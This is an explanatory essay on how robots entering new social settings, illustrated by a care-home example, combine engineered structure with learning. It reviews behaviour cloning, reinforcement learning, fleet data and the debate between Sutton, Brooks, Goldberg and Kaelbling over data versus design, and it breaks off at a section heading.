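# Combining built-in design and learning in robots that enter new social settings

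## What in a robot is built in, and what is learned?

Robots that work around people in homes, hospitals, shops and streets get their behaviour from two sources. Engineers program some of it, and the robot's software learns the rest from examples or from the results of its own attempts. Some of this learning happens before the robot leaves its makers, and some happens during deployment, when it works among the people it serves. The balance between programming and learning matters most when a robot enters a setting its makers have never seen. They can't specify in advance how the people there live, so the robot has to learn this after it arrives, but it shouldn't have to learn from scratch how to avoid knocking people over.

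In an invented example, a wheeled helper robot with one arm has spent a year in a care home called Elm House, carrying drinks and reminding residents of appointments, and now moves to another home, Harbour House. At Elm House, staff use first names and everyone eats at noon in one dining room. At Harbour House, residents expect "Mr" and "Mrs", lunch comes to the bedrooms, and nobody disturbs a resident between two and three in the afternoon without good reason.

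Care homes suit the example because they are partly alike. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) finds that they have more regular layouts than private houses, with repeated room types, and staff who can reset a stuck machine. But furniture still moves, staff rotate, and walkers and hoists clutter the corridors. Such a move is also close to commercial practice. *Japan's donut robotics and Charm Care Build New Eldercare Business Model* (APOC Wire, 2026), a press release from a robot maker, reports that a Japanese operator of more than 100 nursing homes has been testing a humanoid in one of them since July 2026. The robot can already patrol, but answering nurse calls is still in development.

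### From sensing to action

Suppose a Harbour House resident asks a robot for a glass of water. *Physical AI*, a survey of the field by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), describes the cycle the robot would then run. Sensors measure the robot's body and surroundings, software turns the measurements into a usable description, a model selects an action, and a controller converts the action into motor commands. Then the sensors measure again. If the gripper misses the glass, the next image shows the glass still on the tray, and the robot can try again.

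The rule at the centre of this cycle, which turns what a robot has sensed into its next action, is its policy. It can be program code, a trained model or a mixture. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2025), in *Rationally Engineering Rational Robots*, define it over the whole history of the robot's inputs and actions, because the latest camera image rarely settles the matter: the clean glasses may be behind a cupboard door that the robot last opened on Tuesday. They then express what engineers want from a policy π as a quantity to make as large as possible:

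Σ V(π, w) · P(w), summed over all possible worlds w

A world w is one complete situation, including the robot's job and how things there behave. P(w) is the probability of meeting that world, and V(π, w) is the value of what happens when the robot follows policy π there. A policy that suits only Elm House does well on a small part of the sum. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez note in a footnote that the formula covers other people only if engineers can model them as following fixed strategies, known or unknown. This limit matters for social robots because residents who change their behavior in response to a robot's arrival do not fit the formula easily.

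The robot uses several pieces of software to fetch the water. One is a rule that caps its speed near people. The rule is a hand-made part, meaning that engineers specified its behaviour directly. It is also a safety filter, a fixed check that alters or blocks any proposed action that would break a stated limit. To recognise a glass in a camera image, engineers train a model instead, because, as Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez observe, people do not know explicitly enough how they interpret images to write the program.

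A robot with a hybrid design combines hand-made and learned parts to produce its behaviour. End-to-end learning instead trains one model to turn sensor input into action, without hand-made stages. Roboticists disagree about how much to program, but even end-to-end learning requires people to make many design choices, including the model's inputs and outputs, the learning algorithm and the range of training environments. The term "end-to-end" can also cover a model that works in stages. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) calls its household system end-to-end, although the system's single model first produces a subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate", and then the movements.

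### What the learned parts learn from

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to copy the actions in recorded demonstrations. As *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes, a person steers the robot through a job, and the recording can hold images, the robot's own state and the commands it received. Training adjusts the model until it responds to the recorded images with something close to the recorded commands. The method needs demonstrations, preferably many and good. *LeRobot* (2026), a paper on an open-source library for robot learning, notes that it needs no score for success and involves less risky experimenting. Its weakness is that the robot can drift into situations unlike those in its training data, a problem the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls covariate shift. For example, if the gripper picks up the glass at a slight tilt, the robot is in a position that the demonstrator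 rarely got into, so the model has few examples to copy and is more likely to make another error.

In reinforcement learning, a robot makes attempts, each attempt is scored with a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to higher rewards more likely. The robot learns from failed attempts as well as successful ones. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports using this method on 16 two-armed robots that restocked groceries, brewed tea and mixed cocktails. An attempt earned 1 if it ended in success and 0 otherwise, and people sometimes intervened. Starting from a pretrained model, one shared policy reached an average success rate of 95 percent across eight tasks. The largest gains came in jobs lasting three to five minutes, where the errors of a policy trained to copy accumulate. It is much harder to score whether a robot was rude to a care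 home resident than whether it made tea, and a care home would not want the robot to learn what is rude by repeated trial.

Vision-language-action models take camera images and instructions and output robot movements. Engineers build them by taking a large model that has learned to connect images and text, largely from the web, and training it further on robot recordings. One such model, built by Black and colleagues, cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes absent from its training data. The team had about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in real homes, but 97.6 percent of the examples in the first training phase came from other sources, such as other robots and the web. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later model from the same company, Physical Intelligence. The team added failed attempts, robots' own earlier runs and videos of people doing chores to the training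 data. They labelled robot recordings for speed, quality and mistakes so that the model could use poor examples without copying them as if they were good.

### Priors that engineers write and priors that training leaves

A prior is anything that shapes a robot's behaviour before it arrives in a setting, whether engineers wrote it or earlier training produced it. The speed cap is a written prior. Another, which Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez would build in, is the assumption that the world contains physical objects, meaning clumps of matter that tend to stay connected. An engineer can find, read and change a written prior in the code.

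Training gives a pretrained model many priors that nobody wrote down. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen has to guess which object on the counter is the drying rack. Black and colleagues give this as a case where the answer must come from prior knowledge, which their model gets from its mixed training data. The web pages in that data presumably also teach it manners, such as what a bedroom is for and how a helper talks to an old woman. This is an inference, since the experiments with these household models measure chores. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez do list restaurant behaviour among the things a robot should learn before delivery. They also regard large language models as a richer and more flexible, but fallible, version of the hand-built knowledge bases of earlier AI. Because there is no list of what such a model has learned, its makers may not discover that it talks to old people as if they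 were toddlers until a resident complains.

Whatever the robot learned during its year at Elm House is a prior at Harbour House, which complicates the distinction between built-in and learned. If the robot stored a note that lunch is at noon, staff can delete the note. But if the year's recordings were used to retrain the model, the habits of Elm House are encoded in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The same weights also encode the skill of holding a glass, so nobody can simply delete the habits.

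### Four times at which behaviour is set

People can set a robot's behaviour when they design it, when they train it before delivery, while it is on site, and when the maker retrains the model on data returned from many robots.

| When | In the care-home example | What changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design | Engineers write the speed cap and choose the sensors | Code and structure, no weights |
| Training before delivery | The model learns from demonstrations to grasp a glass | Weights |
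| Adaptation on site | A nurse enters how each resident likes to be addressed | Usually notes and settings only; weights in some systems |
| Retraining on returned data | The maker pools recordings from many homes and sends out a new model | Weights, on every robot that receives the update |

In Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez's plan, the robot should already be able to move about, handle objects and hold a basic conversation when it arrives. It will have to learn local details, such as who the people are, how the rooms are arranged and where the whisks are kept, from a handful of demonstrations and a little practice. But it can start with a narrow version of a task, such as laying the table with only the everyday blue dishes, and generalise later.

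Much of this adaptation does not change the model's weights. Gao and colleagues point out that, without any training, new observations can change the robot's next action and a stored record can change what it does next month. In the dementia-care system described in *An Edge–Host–Cloud Architecture* (Zhao, Lopez and colleagues, 2026), relatives and carers enter a person's life history through a web portal, and the robot's language model uses that profile in conversation. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) discusses the possibility that long-term companion robots build such profiles themselves over repeated meetings, covering routines, style of speech and preferences. Settings are simpler still, because a nurse can change them without having to alter the model's weights. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend that staff be able to adjust how close the robot comes, and to review, pause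 or reset whatever it has adapted.

Skills can also stay outside the weights. *Teach and Grow* (2026) proposes a design in which a person teaches the robot a new task and the system keeps the result as an explicit behaviour, separate from the trained policy. Those behaviours can later supply training data for a faster policy, so a lesson first stored outside the weights may end up in them. Spoken instructions can too. Ai and colleagues talked their robot step by step through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, and such coaching can later be used to train the model to give itself the instructions.

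Retraining on returned data is the most powerful of the four for skills that are the same everywhere. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) improved a shared policy using pooled attempts from up to 96 robots. Human operators marked each attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene. The software then looked for moments in successful runs that resembled the moments before failures, and trained the policy more heavily on those moments from successful runs. In 120 trials on two robots that had contributed no training data, the success rate for packaging a phone rose from 79.2 to 98.3 percent.

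Pooling recordings from different buildings works so well for gripping a phone because a good grip is good in any building. The quiet hour at Harbour House, however, is a local custom. A model trained on recordings from a hundred homes might lose the custom among the other ninety-nine, or apply it in homes that don't have it and delay residents' tea. Ai and colleagues found a related problem in chores, where a model trained naively on recordings of the same job done in different ways tends to average them and do the job badly. They addressed this by labelling the recordings. Labelling them by home might help with customs, but the tasks involving phone packaging and air fryers did not test that.

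### What makes a social setting new

A social norm is a shared expectation about what is permitted in a group, which people uphold by reacting to violations. A sanction is a reaction, such as a rebuke, that marks an action as a violation. Norms need not be written down. *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020) counts rules about how close to stand to someone while talking as norms.

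Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, give a stricter definition suited to programming. A norm is an instruction to do or avoid an action in a given context, provided that enough people follow it and also demand it of one another. The demand separates norms, such as queuing for coffee, from habits, such as putting milk in it, which many people do but nobody insists on. Malle and colleagues leave sanctions out of their definition because a community might have a norm that no one has ever needed to enforce. This is reasonable, but it creates a difficulty for robots. A robot's sensors detect conduct and reactions but not expectations, so it may have little besides reactions such as sanctions to tell a norm from a habit.

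Harbour House can be new to the robot because the people there have different names, walking aids and hearing problems. If their customs matched those of Elm House, new notes would cover most of the difference. If the customs differ, new notes are not enough. The robot's existing behaviour will be wrong from the first morning, and someone will probably say so. People vary in how they interpret touch, gaze and distance, and Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues cite trials in which adapting greetings and forms of address made people more comfortable, provided the robot did so openly.

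New exceptions to a familiar custom are harder to notice. Staff in both homes knock before entering a bedroom. At Harbour House, they flick the light switch instead for one resident who is deaf, and they walk straight in if they hear a thud from the room of another who falls at night. A robot that always knocks will be right at nearly every door, so it will get few corrections, and those few will concern the residents for whom a mistake matters most.

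Norms do seem to be specific to particular settings. When Malle and colleagues asked people which rules applied in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95 percent of the rules they named belonged to only one scene. This figure comes from early research and counts only the rules people thought to mention, so it may understate how much the scenes share. Agreement also varied, from 94 percent for the most widely shared norm to 21 percent for the eighth. Malle and colleagues conclude that a robot will seldom be able to estimate how many people obey a norm just by watching. They propose that the designer supply a starting value, which the robot then corrects by observing people and asking them. A robot that keeps knocking at a deaf resident's door, for example, would learn more by asking a nurse once. Experiments on norm learning have begun to test how well machines can do this.

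## Why do roboticists disagree about programming and end-to-end learning?

An engineer who wants a care-home robot to knock at bedroom doors can write a rule for it, or record people knocking and train a policy on the recordings. The rule takes minutes to write, and anyone can check it. The trained policy may handle cases the engineer forgot, such as a door that is already ajar. Roboticists have built machines both ways for decades, and they disagree largely because of how those machines performed.

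### Two traditions

Turing (1950) estimated that sixty programmers might need fifty years to write a program that could pass for a person in conversation. He suggested writing a much simpler program, comparable to a child's mind, and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was mostly blank, like a new notebook. The teacher could use rewards and punishments, much as in reinforcement learning today. But Turing saw that this would be slow, because each reward or punishment conveys little information, so he wanted the teacher to be able to give instructions in a language as well. A care-home robot has the same difficulty, since it may not be able to tell from a rebuke what it did wrong. Turing left open how much to build into the child machine, which could be as simple as possible or start with a complete system of logic.

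Shakey, a wheeled robot with a television camera, had much more built in. SRI, a Californian research institute, worked on it from 1966 to 1972, and *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) collects the project's technical reports. The system had five levels. The lowest was the vehicle, with its radio link to a computer. The second consisted of elementary commands such as ROLL and TILT, and the third of ready-made skills such as PUSH and GO TO, which the team compared to an animal's instincts. At the fourth level, a planner called STRIPS arranged these skills into a sequence that would accomplish a given task, and a program at the top level carried out and monitored the sequence. Shakey could also store a plan in generalised form and reuse it, so it did learn a little.

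All this worked in rooms the team had simplified for the camera. They painted the boxes and wedges red, grey or white, chose floor tiles without visible markings, and arranged the lighting to leave almost no shadows. They described their progress towards general vision as "very small indeed".

In the 1980s Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, built robots that had no central map or planner. He wrote layers of simple behaviours that ran at the same time and linked sensor readings almost directly to the motors. One layer kept the robot from hitting things, another made it wander, and another sent it towards places to explore. Such a robot could react quickly when someone stepped in front of it, because it had no plan to revise first. But people had designed every layer by hand, so Brooks disagreed with the builders of planning robots mainly about what engineers should program, rather than whether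 they should program robots' behaviour at all.

ALVINN, a neural network that steered a van at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988, learned to drive from examples. Pomerleau describes the network in *ALVINN*. It had 29 hidden units and used a 30-by-32-pixel camera image and readings from a laser range finder to choose among 45 steering directions. He trained it on 1,200 artificial road images, each paired with the correct direction. It then drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second. His colleagues' hand-written program drove the same course about as accurately and twice as fast, though it ran on a more powerful computer. They had spent many months writing and tuning such programs, while ALVINN trained in half an hour. Pomerleau concluded that "the data, not the programmer" determined which image features mattered.

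The half hour does not include the time spent writing the software that drew the artificial roads. Pomerleau had also given the network only the blue part of the colour image, because road and verge differed most there. ALVINN had trouble at forks, where it could swing between the two branches. Pomerleau warned that a network trained on a human driver would need examples of recovering from mistakes, which good drivers seldom provide. This problem, called covariate shift, still affects behaviour cloning. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a later version that learned from a person's driving in under five minutes.

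Today's vision-language-action models apply the same idea to arms and hands, with far more data. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, an essay by a roboticist who used to favour planning and modular methods, attributes much of the recent progress to cheap recording equipment. A kit with four small arms costs a little over $30,000, about the price of a single arm when the author was a student, and handheld tools let people record demonstrations without a robot. Most of these models join a part that interprets images and language to a part that produces short stretches of movement. The author therefore expects even end-to-end systems to have modules, but ones shaped by training and the available data, with less top-down design.

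Eric Jang, then at Google, explained in *Science and Engineering for Learning Robots* (2021) why he preferred end-to-end learning to hand-written routines. To make a robot spread jam on toast, a programmer might write separate routines for holding the slice, scooping the jam and spreading it. But the toaster may be unplugged, the jar may be nearly empty, or the only slice left may be the crust. Each case needs more code, and Jang thought it hopeless to write code for them all. The exceptions at Harbour House, such as flicking the light switch for the deaf resident, look similar, but a nurse can state each one in a sentence.

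Jang also described one way learned policies depend on programmed parts. His recordings reflected the hand-written software that moved the robot's joints. When colleagues changed that software months later, policies trained on the old recordings worked less well.

### Sutton's lesson and Brooks's reply

By 2019, learning had overtaken hand-written methods in several fields outside robotics. Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, generalized from these cases in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge into a system, which always helps at first, but that progress then levels off and a general method using much more computation eventually overtakes it.

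Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The chess program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton thinks this happens because computation keeps getting cheaper. Built-in knowledge appeals to researchers who plan for the computers they have, but a few years later someone with a better computer no longer needs it. He wanted people to build in only methods of discovery, chiefly search and learning, and to leave out their own ideas about space, objects and other agents. This conflicts directly with the view of Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, who would build in the assumption that the world contains physical objects.

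The pattern Sutton describes is real, but his argument depends on having a method that can turn extra computation into better performance. A Go program can play millions of games against itself overnight, but a robot can't learn to handle glasses by dropping millions of real ones. None of his four cases involves handling physical objects. He also grants that built-in knowledge helps in the short term, which is what matters to a care home buying a robot this year.

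Brooks replied six days later in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that learning systems move the human work to another place. Sutton's vision example relies on convolutional networks, whose human-designed structure lets them recognise a cat in the same way wherever it appears in the picture. Brooks also pointed to a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with bits of tape on it for a 45 mph speed-limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red. He argued that engineers who correct it with a much larger set of labelled pictures are still supplying knowledge, through the labels. He wanted researchers to count all the resources a solution uses, including electricity and the work of the people who prepare the data. A self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain.

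Brooks is right that people remain involved, but this doesn't show that hand-programming would have taken less work or produced better results. Sutton also objects mostly to rules for recognising one kind of object, rather than to network structures that suit every kind of picture. Brooks later acknowledged, in his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, that learned systems for speech, images and language had worked far better than anything before them, and that this had surprised him. He still maintained that each success depended on engineers preparing the input. Speech systems, for example, usually split the sound into short frames and frequency bands before any learning starts.

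### The 2025 debate

In May 2025 the International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA) closed in Atlanta with a formal debate on whether data will solve robotics. Ken Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, moderated. Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) published the arguments that August in *Science Robotics*, under the title *Data will solve robotics and automation*. *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, from MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL), gives each speaker's reasons, though CSAIL employs three of the six.

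Daniela Rus, the laboratory's director, argued for learning from data. She said that physics provides clean models for controlled environments, but that the models' assumptions fail elsewhere. No one can derive laundry folding from first principles. Her team puts sensors on volunteers while they chop vegetables and pour liquids, and records their movements, gaze and fingertip pressure. She hopes to capture rare events that a programmer would leave out, such as an ingredient slipping.

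Russ Tedrake, also of MIT, described a two-armed robot that had learned to core and slice apples, adjusting its grip to each one. Engineers used to program the movements a robot uses to recover from an error, but Tedrake observed that as his team added demonstrations of more tasks, some of these movements appeared without anyone programming them. If this continues, it would resolve Pomerleau's old worry about recovery.

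Leslie Kaelbling, who co-wrote the plan for building in structure before delivery, argued for mathematical models. Without them, she said, engineers risk building systems that work "until they suddenly don't", which is unacceptable where safety is at stake. Aude Billard of the Swiss university EPFL argued that robotics differs from language and vision because real-world data are scarce, simulations are limited and tasks vary endlessly. She argued that collecting more data without an underlying structure would therefore produce brittle systems. Frank Park of Seoul National University said that physics and biology offer principles of motion and force that learning from data alone can't fully capture. He added that researchers can also use a good model to decide which data to collect.

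Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech wanted to mix the two approaches, and The Robot Report's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics, data, and computing* (2025) places him between the two sides. He gave the example of robots that handle objects together with others. Robots trained only on raw data struggled with unusual cases that a physics-informed model could anticipate. Like the apple slicer, this example is an illustration, and MIT CSAIL gives no success rates for either.

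The two sides agreed more than the motion suggests. Rus called solutions from first principles "powerful and elegant" for the tasks they fit. She and Tedrake compared robotics to sailing ships and early aircraft, which worked before people understood why, but they also said that mathematical models provide the structure needed to interpret experience. Tedrake concluded that robots will probably need both, and that it is unsettled "which takes the lead, and when".

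Whether data or mathematical models should lead still matters in practice. A team that puts data first starts with a large trained policy and adds hand-made parts where it fails, while a team that puts mathematical models first starts with a structure it understands and trains parts to fill the gaps. The two teams would hire different people and collect different recordings. At Harbour House, they would also look for the cause in different places when the robot did something odd.

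### The shortage of robot data

In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) quantified the scarcity that Billard described. Goldberg estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. Robots need different data, video matched with the commands that moved the motors. The largest such collection that people had recorded by steering robots remotely came to about one year.

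He saw problems with the obvious ways to get more data. Simulation works well for robots that walk or fly, but not for handling objects, where tiny errors in friction and contact matter. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but software can't recover the movements of fingers and objects from it precisely enough.

Goldberg prefers to collect data from robots that already do useful work. Waymo's taxis and Ambi Robotics' parcel-sorting machines combine learned parts with conventional engineering, such as geometric planning of movements and filtering of sensor signals. Engineers can test and replace each module separately. This makes the machines reliable enough for commercial use, with people stepping in when they fail, and the machines record data while they work. Goldberg calls the conventional part "good old-fashioned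 engineering". He accepts Sutton's trend and believes that robots without such engineering will eventually do better, but he doubts that the public and investors will wait that long.

Goldberg co-founded Ambi, so he has a commercial interest in this argument. Ambi's data also shows the argument's limits. Its machines collected 22 years of data in four years, more than twenty times the largest remote-control collection, but all of it comes from parcels. Sorting 100 million parcels doesn't teach a robot to hand a cup to someone with a tremor. Goldberg proposes expanding gradually from one skill to a neighbouring one, but many such steps separate sorting parcels from helping people.

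The target of 100,000 years is also questionable, because it assumes that robots need about as much robot data as language models need text. Vision-language-action models also learn from web data, and the survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) credits that data with abilities like recognising objects and planning. The household model of Black and colleagues suggests that simple chores may need only a modest amount of robot data. Nobody knows how much a general-purpose robot would need.

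Brooks raises a different objection in his essay on dexterity. He argues that the recordings leave out touch, a problem that more data of the same kind would not solve. Companies such as Tesla and Figure planned to train humanoid robots largely on video of people working with their hands. Brooks cites research that found about 17,000 pressure receptors in the hairless skin of a human hand, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. He also describes a filmed experiment in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. When her fingertips are anaesthetised, she fumbles and drops matches and takes about four times as long, although she can still see. Video captures her finger movements in both cases but not the sense of touch she lost in the second.

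Brooks contrasts touch with speech. Telephone engineers had spent decades working out which parts of a voice signal a listener needs, and speech recognition built on their work. There is no comparable technology for recording touch and playing it back. Brooks mentions a promising device from MIT that attaches a robot hand to a person's glove, so that the robot's fingers copy the person's while touch sensors record the contact.

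Brooks runs a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, and investors have asked him why he bothers when humanoids are coming. That gives him a reason to be sceptical, but it doesn't affect the match experiment. The experiment's relevance depends on the job. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who points out that folding towels needs little sense of touch and a precision of only one to three centimetres. Helping an old man with his shirt buttons would need much more of both.

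### Replies in 2026

In a January interview, *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026), Goldberg again describes a severe shortage of data about real physical interaction. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) presents a vision-language-action model trained on over 100,000 hours of real-world trajectories, or more than eleven years of continuous recording. This is roughly ten times the figure Goldberg gave a year earlier, but still nearly 9,000 times less than his target. The comparison is loose because Goldberg was counting recordings from robots, and handheld tools now let people record trajectories without a robot.

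*Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) answers the data argument more directly. Its team assembled about 38,100 hours of openly available robot recordings and first-person videos of people, without collecting any new data itself. The team reports that the resulting model generalised beyond its training, and suggests that the data barrier may be lower than most researchers assume. This weakens Goldberg's dismissal of video, although footage from a head-mounted camera shows the hands much better than a typical YouTube clip. The team adds that the result depends on good tools for selecting the data and converting human movements into robot movements. Building those tools is the kind of human design that Brooks said would move elsewhere.

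Other work suggests that the amount of data is too crude a measure. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) separates breadth, the range of objects and places a robot can handle, from the precision of its movements, and treats the two as largely independent. A robot could therefore recognise many kinds of cup but still spill the tea when it moves one. *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) found that a policy generalised better when trained on more objects, but that the gains shrank as performance approached an upper limit. No success rate can pass 100 percent, so levelling off counts against relying on more data only if the limit is low. The system was also a hybrid, with one model to find the object and another to produce the movement, and an end-to-end model might level off at a different point.

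With people on hand to intervene, robots may be able to collect useful data before engineering has made them reliable, contrary to Goldberg's claim. Wang and colleagues' tea-brewing robots improved their policy on the job, and the people who intervened did some of the work that Goldberg assigns to engineering. This may be harder to arrange in a care home, where a nurse with other duties would have to step in. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026), a survey from August, cites both Goldberg and the ICRA debate and still treats the roles of data, models and engineering as an open question.

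### What each side predicts

Most of these arguments are about handling objects, and nobody in the debate made a specific prediction about customs or manners. The forecasts below are therefore relevant to whether a robot can do its chores at Harbour House, but only indirectly to whether the residents will want it there. Only Brooks gave firm dates. The third column lists the results that would count against each forecast.

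| Who | Prediction | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sutton | Built-in knowledge helps at first, then holds progress back, and general methods with more computation overtake it | Robots with much built-in knowledge stay ahead as data and computation grow |
| Rus and Tedrake | Larger and more varied recordings let robots recover from errors that nobody programmed for, and work across different homes and hospitals | Recovery stops improving as recordings grow, or fails in new buildings |
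| Kaelbling, Billard and Park | Robots trained without mathematical structure prove brittle and can fail without warning | End-to-end robots work safely for long periods in changing conditions |
| Garg | Mixed systems handle unusual cases better than purely learned ones | Purely learned robots do as well on the same cases |
| Goldberg | For the next few years, robots that combine engineering and learning are the surest way to reliable work and useful data; purely learned ones surpass them later | Purely learned robots reach reliable commercial work first |
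| Brooks | The first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away, and video alone will not produce dexterity | A humanoid does such work at a profit before 2035, or becomes dexterous from video alone |

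## Why might a robot need both careful design and learning?

Kaelbling spoke for mathematical models in the Atlanta debate, but she does not believe that engineers can write a robot's whole policy. As a new graduate at SRI, she had to program a robot to drive down a hallway using sonar. She spent weeks revising the program as the robot kept crashing. Kaelbling (2020) recalled in *Doing for robots what nature did for us*, a talk at MIT, that when the program finally worked, she, not the robot, had learned to navigate by sonar. She decided that in future the robot should do the learning. She turned to reinforcement learning, but by 1995 she had concluded that this wasn't enough either. She wrote then that an intelligent agent needs "lots of structure and many small circumscribed learning problems". Her 2025 chapter with Lozano-Pérez argues for combining built-in structure with learning.

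### What the makers want from a policy

Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez start from a robot's average performance over all possible worlds, which is the sum of V(π, w) · P(w). Here V(π, w) is the value of following policy π in world w, and P(w) is the probability of meeting that world. Engineers should make this average as large as possible.

An example with invented scores shows how the sum bears on learning. Suppose a maker sells to two kinds of care home, one run like Elm House and the other like Harbour House. A robot with Elm House's customs fixed in its code scores 10 in homes like Elm House and 4 in the others. Another robot spends its first week asking staff how they do things. It loses some points for that week and scores 8 in every home. If nine in ten homes resemble Elm House, the fixed robot has the higher average, 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4. If only half do, its average falls to 7 and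 the robot that asks does better.

Whether a robot should learn depends on how varied its destinations are. Kaelbling hoped this view would make the dispute somewhat less dogmatic, because once someone specifies the probabilities and the values, some program is best, whichever school of robotics it comes from. Engineers still have to find that program, and she thinks they mostly disagree about how to do so.

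A robot that does well on average can also cause serious harm in a particular setting. When an audience member asked about the worst case, Kaelbling agreed that a more risk-averse measure would be better, since a robot shouldn't burn down one house and make up for it by doing very well in another. Similarly, if a robot knocks over a resident in one care home, good service in ninety-nine others does not compensate that resident.

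### Pure design and pure evolution

Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez describe two extreme ways of finding a policy. In one, pure design, engineers use their knowledge of mathematics, physics and psychology to write as much of the policy as they can, but still include learning algorithms for the robot to use on site. This approach has worked for space missions and nuclear reactors, where the input signals are fairly simple and the programmers understand the possible situations in detail. Their MIT group, LIS, also cites Boston Dynamics' robots as an example of direct engineering on a narrow problem.

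In pure evolution, engineers build a simulation that covers the worlds the robot might enter. They then run a general learning algorithm in it, with as few assumptions about those worlds as possible, until it finds a policy that does well on average. If the robot needs to learn on site, its method for doing so must also come from this training. Sutton's advice points towards this end of the range.

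Four criteria help to choose a position between the extremes:

- how much work people must do, including building simulations and collecting data
- how much computation or practice the robot needs before delivery
- how well it performs on site, including how much training a new ability takes
- how much computation it needs on site to choose each action

Pure design takes a lot of human work, while pure evolution takes a lot of computation. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez concede that learned policies substantially outperform more heavily engineered ones at walking and dexterous handling, and that they run fast enough for rapid control. A robot that plans its actions needs more computing time before it acts. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez also value software that people can debug, explain and make safety guarantees about. These qualities are not among their four main criteria, but a care home might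 well rank them first.

### The argument in steps

1. A robot's makers want the policy that does best on average over all the worlds it might enter.
2. For a household or hospital robot, those worlds vary enormously. Objects differ in shape, weight and friction. Putting away a box of sugar may mean reorganising a shelf first, and a camera can't see into a closed drawer. Each difficulty multiplies the others.
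3. Engineers cannot write the whole policy, because people don't know explicitly enough how they interpret images or control their movements.
4. A learning algorithm with very little built-in structure could find a good policy in principle, but only with an intractable amount of varied experience and computation.
5. People do know some things that hold in almost every world, such as that objects tend to stay in one piece and that most actions change only a few things. Engineers can use this knowledge to divide the policy into parts that a robot can learn separately, from much less data.
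6. Some facts are available only on site, so the robot has to learn them after it arrives.
7. Engineers should therefore design the structure, train general skills before delivery and let the robot learn local details on the job.

Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez present this combination as "one (not the only!) way" to build such a robot. It is hard to dispute that engineers can't write a vision system line by line, or that nobody at the factory knows about Harbour House's quiet hour. The most debatable part of the argument is the forecast that learning with little built-in structure would take too much experience.

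The work therefore has three phases. In the first, called mind design, engineers choose the software's main parts and basic commitments, such as representing the world as objects in three-dimensional space. In the factory, they train or program general skills, including recognising objects, predicting whether a stack will topple, walking on rough ground and working out where a person is heading. On the job, the robot learns from instruction, demonstration and its own experiments, some of which it runs when it is idle.

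A robot's mistakes do more harm on the job than in the factory. A simulated robot can drop a million cups, and its makers pay only for the computation. After delivery, a bad action can hurt someone or break something. Kaelbling therefore argued that researchers should judge learning on the job by the total reward a robot earns from its first attempt onwards, rather than by how good it eventually becomes. A robot that eventually learned perfect manners would still score badly if it insulted every resident while learning.

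### How structure saves data

Suppose the robot has to judge whether a visit to a bedroom will be welcome. The answer depends on the hour, the errand, the resident and how busy the home is, and each of these factors can take ten values. A robot that assumes nothing about how the factors combine needs a separate score for every combination, or 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 scores. At twenty visits a day, trying each combination once would take at least 500 days.

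If the effects are separable, each value adds or subtracts the same number of points whatever the other three factors are. The robot then needs ten entries for each factor, or 40 in all, and adds four of them to score a visit. A few days of varied visits could fill in the table. With a fifth factor, the robot would need only 50 entries to cover 100,000 combinations.

Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez look for similar ways to reduce what a robot must learn, using regularities in how actions work. One example is the rule that moving a container also moves any light object it holds. A robot can learn the details once, with a cup on a tray, and apply them to towels in a basket. They also describe a robot that had learned to push and to pour as separate skills. When it had to pour material into a bowl beyond its reach, it pushed the bowl closer with one hand and poured with the other, although it had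 never trained on the combination.

Mathematical analysis also suggests that built-in structure can reduce the number of training examples needed. In *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024) modelled how many examples a neural network needs as the number of dimensions in which its input can vary increases. For an ordinary network, the number of examples grew exponentially. Some tasks, however, are sums of simpler tasks that each depend on only a few dimensions of the input. For a network divided in the same way, the number of examples did not depend on the total number of dimensions. The proof treats a network's output as a linear function of its adjustable weights, which is only approximately true of real networks, but the predictions broadly matched experiments on artificial tasks built from sine waves.

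### When the assumed structure is wrong

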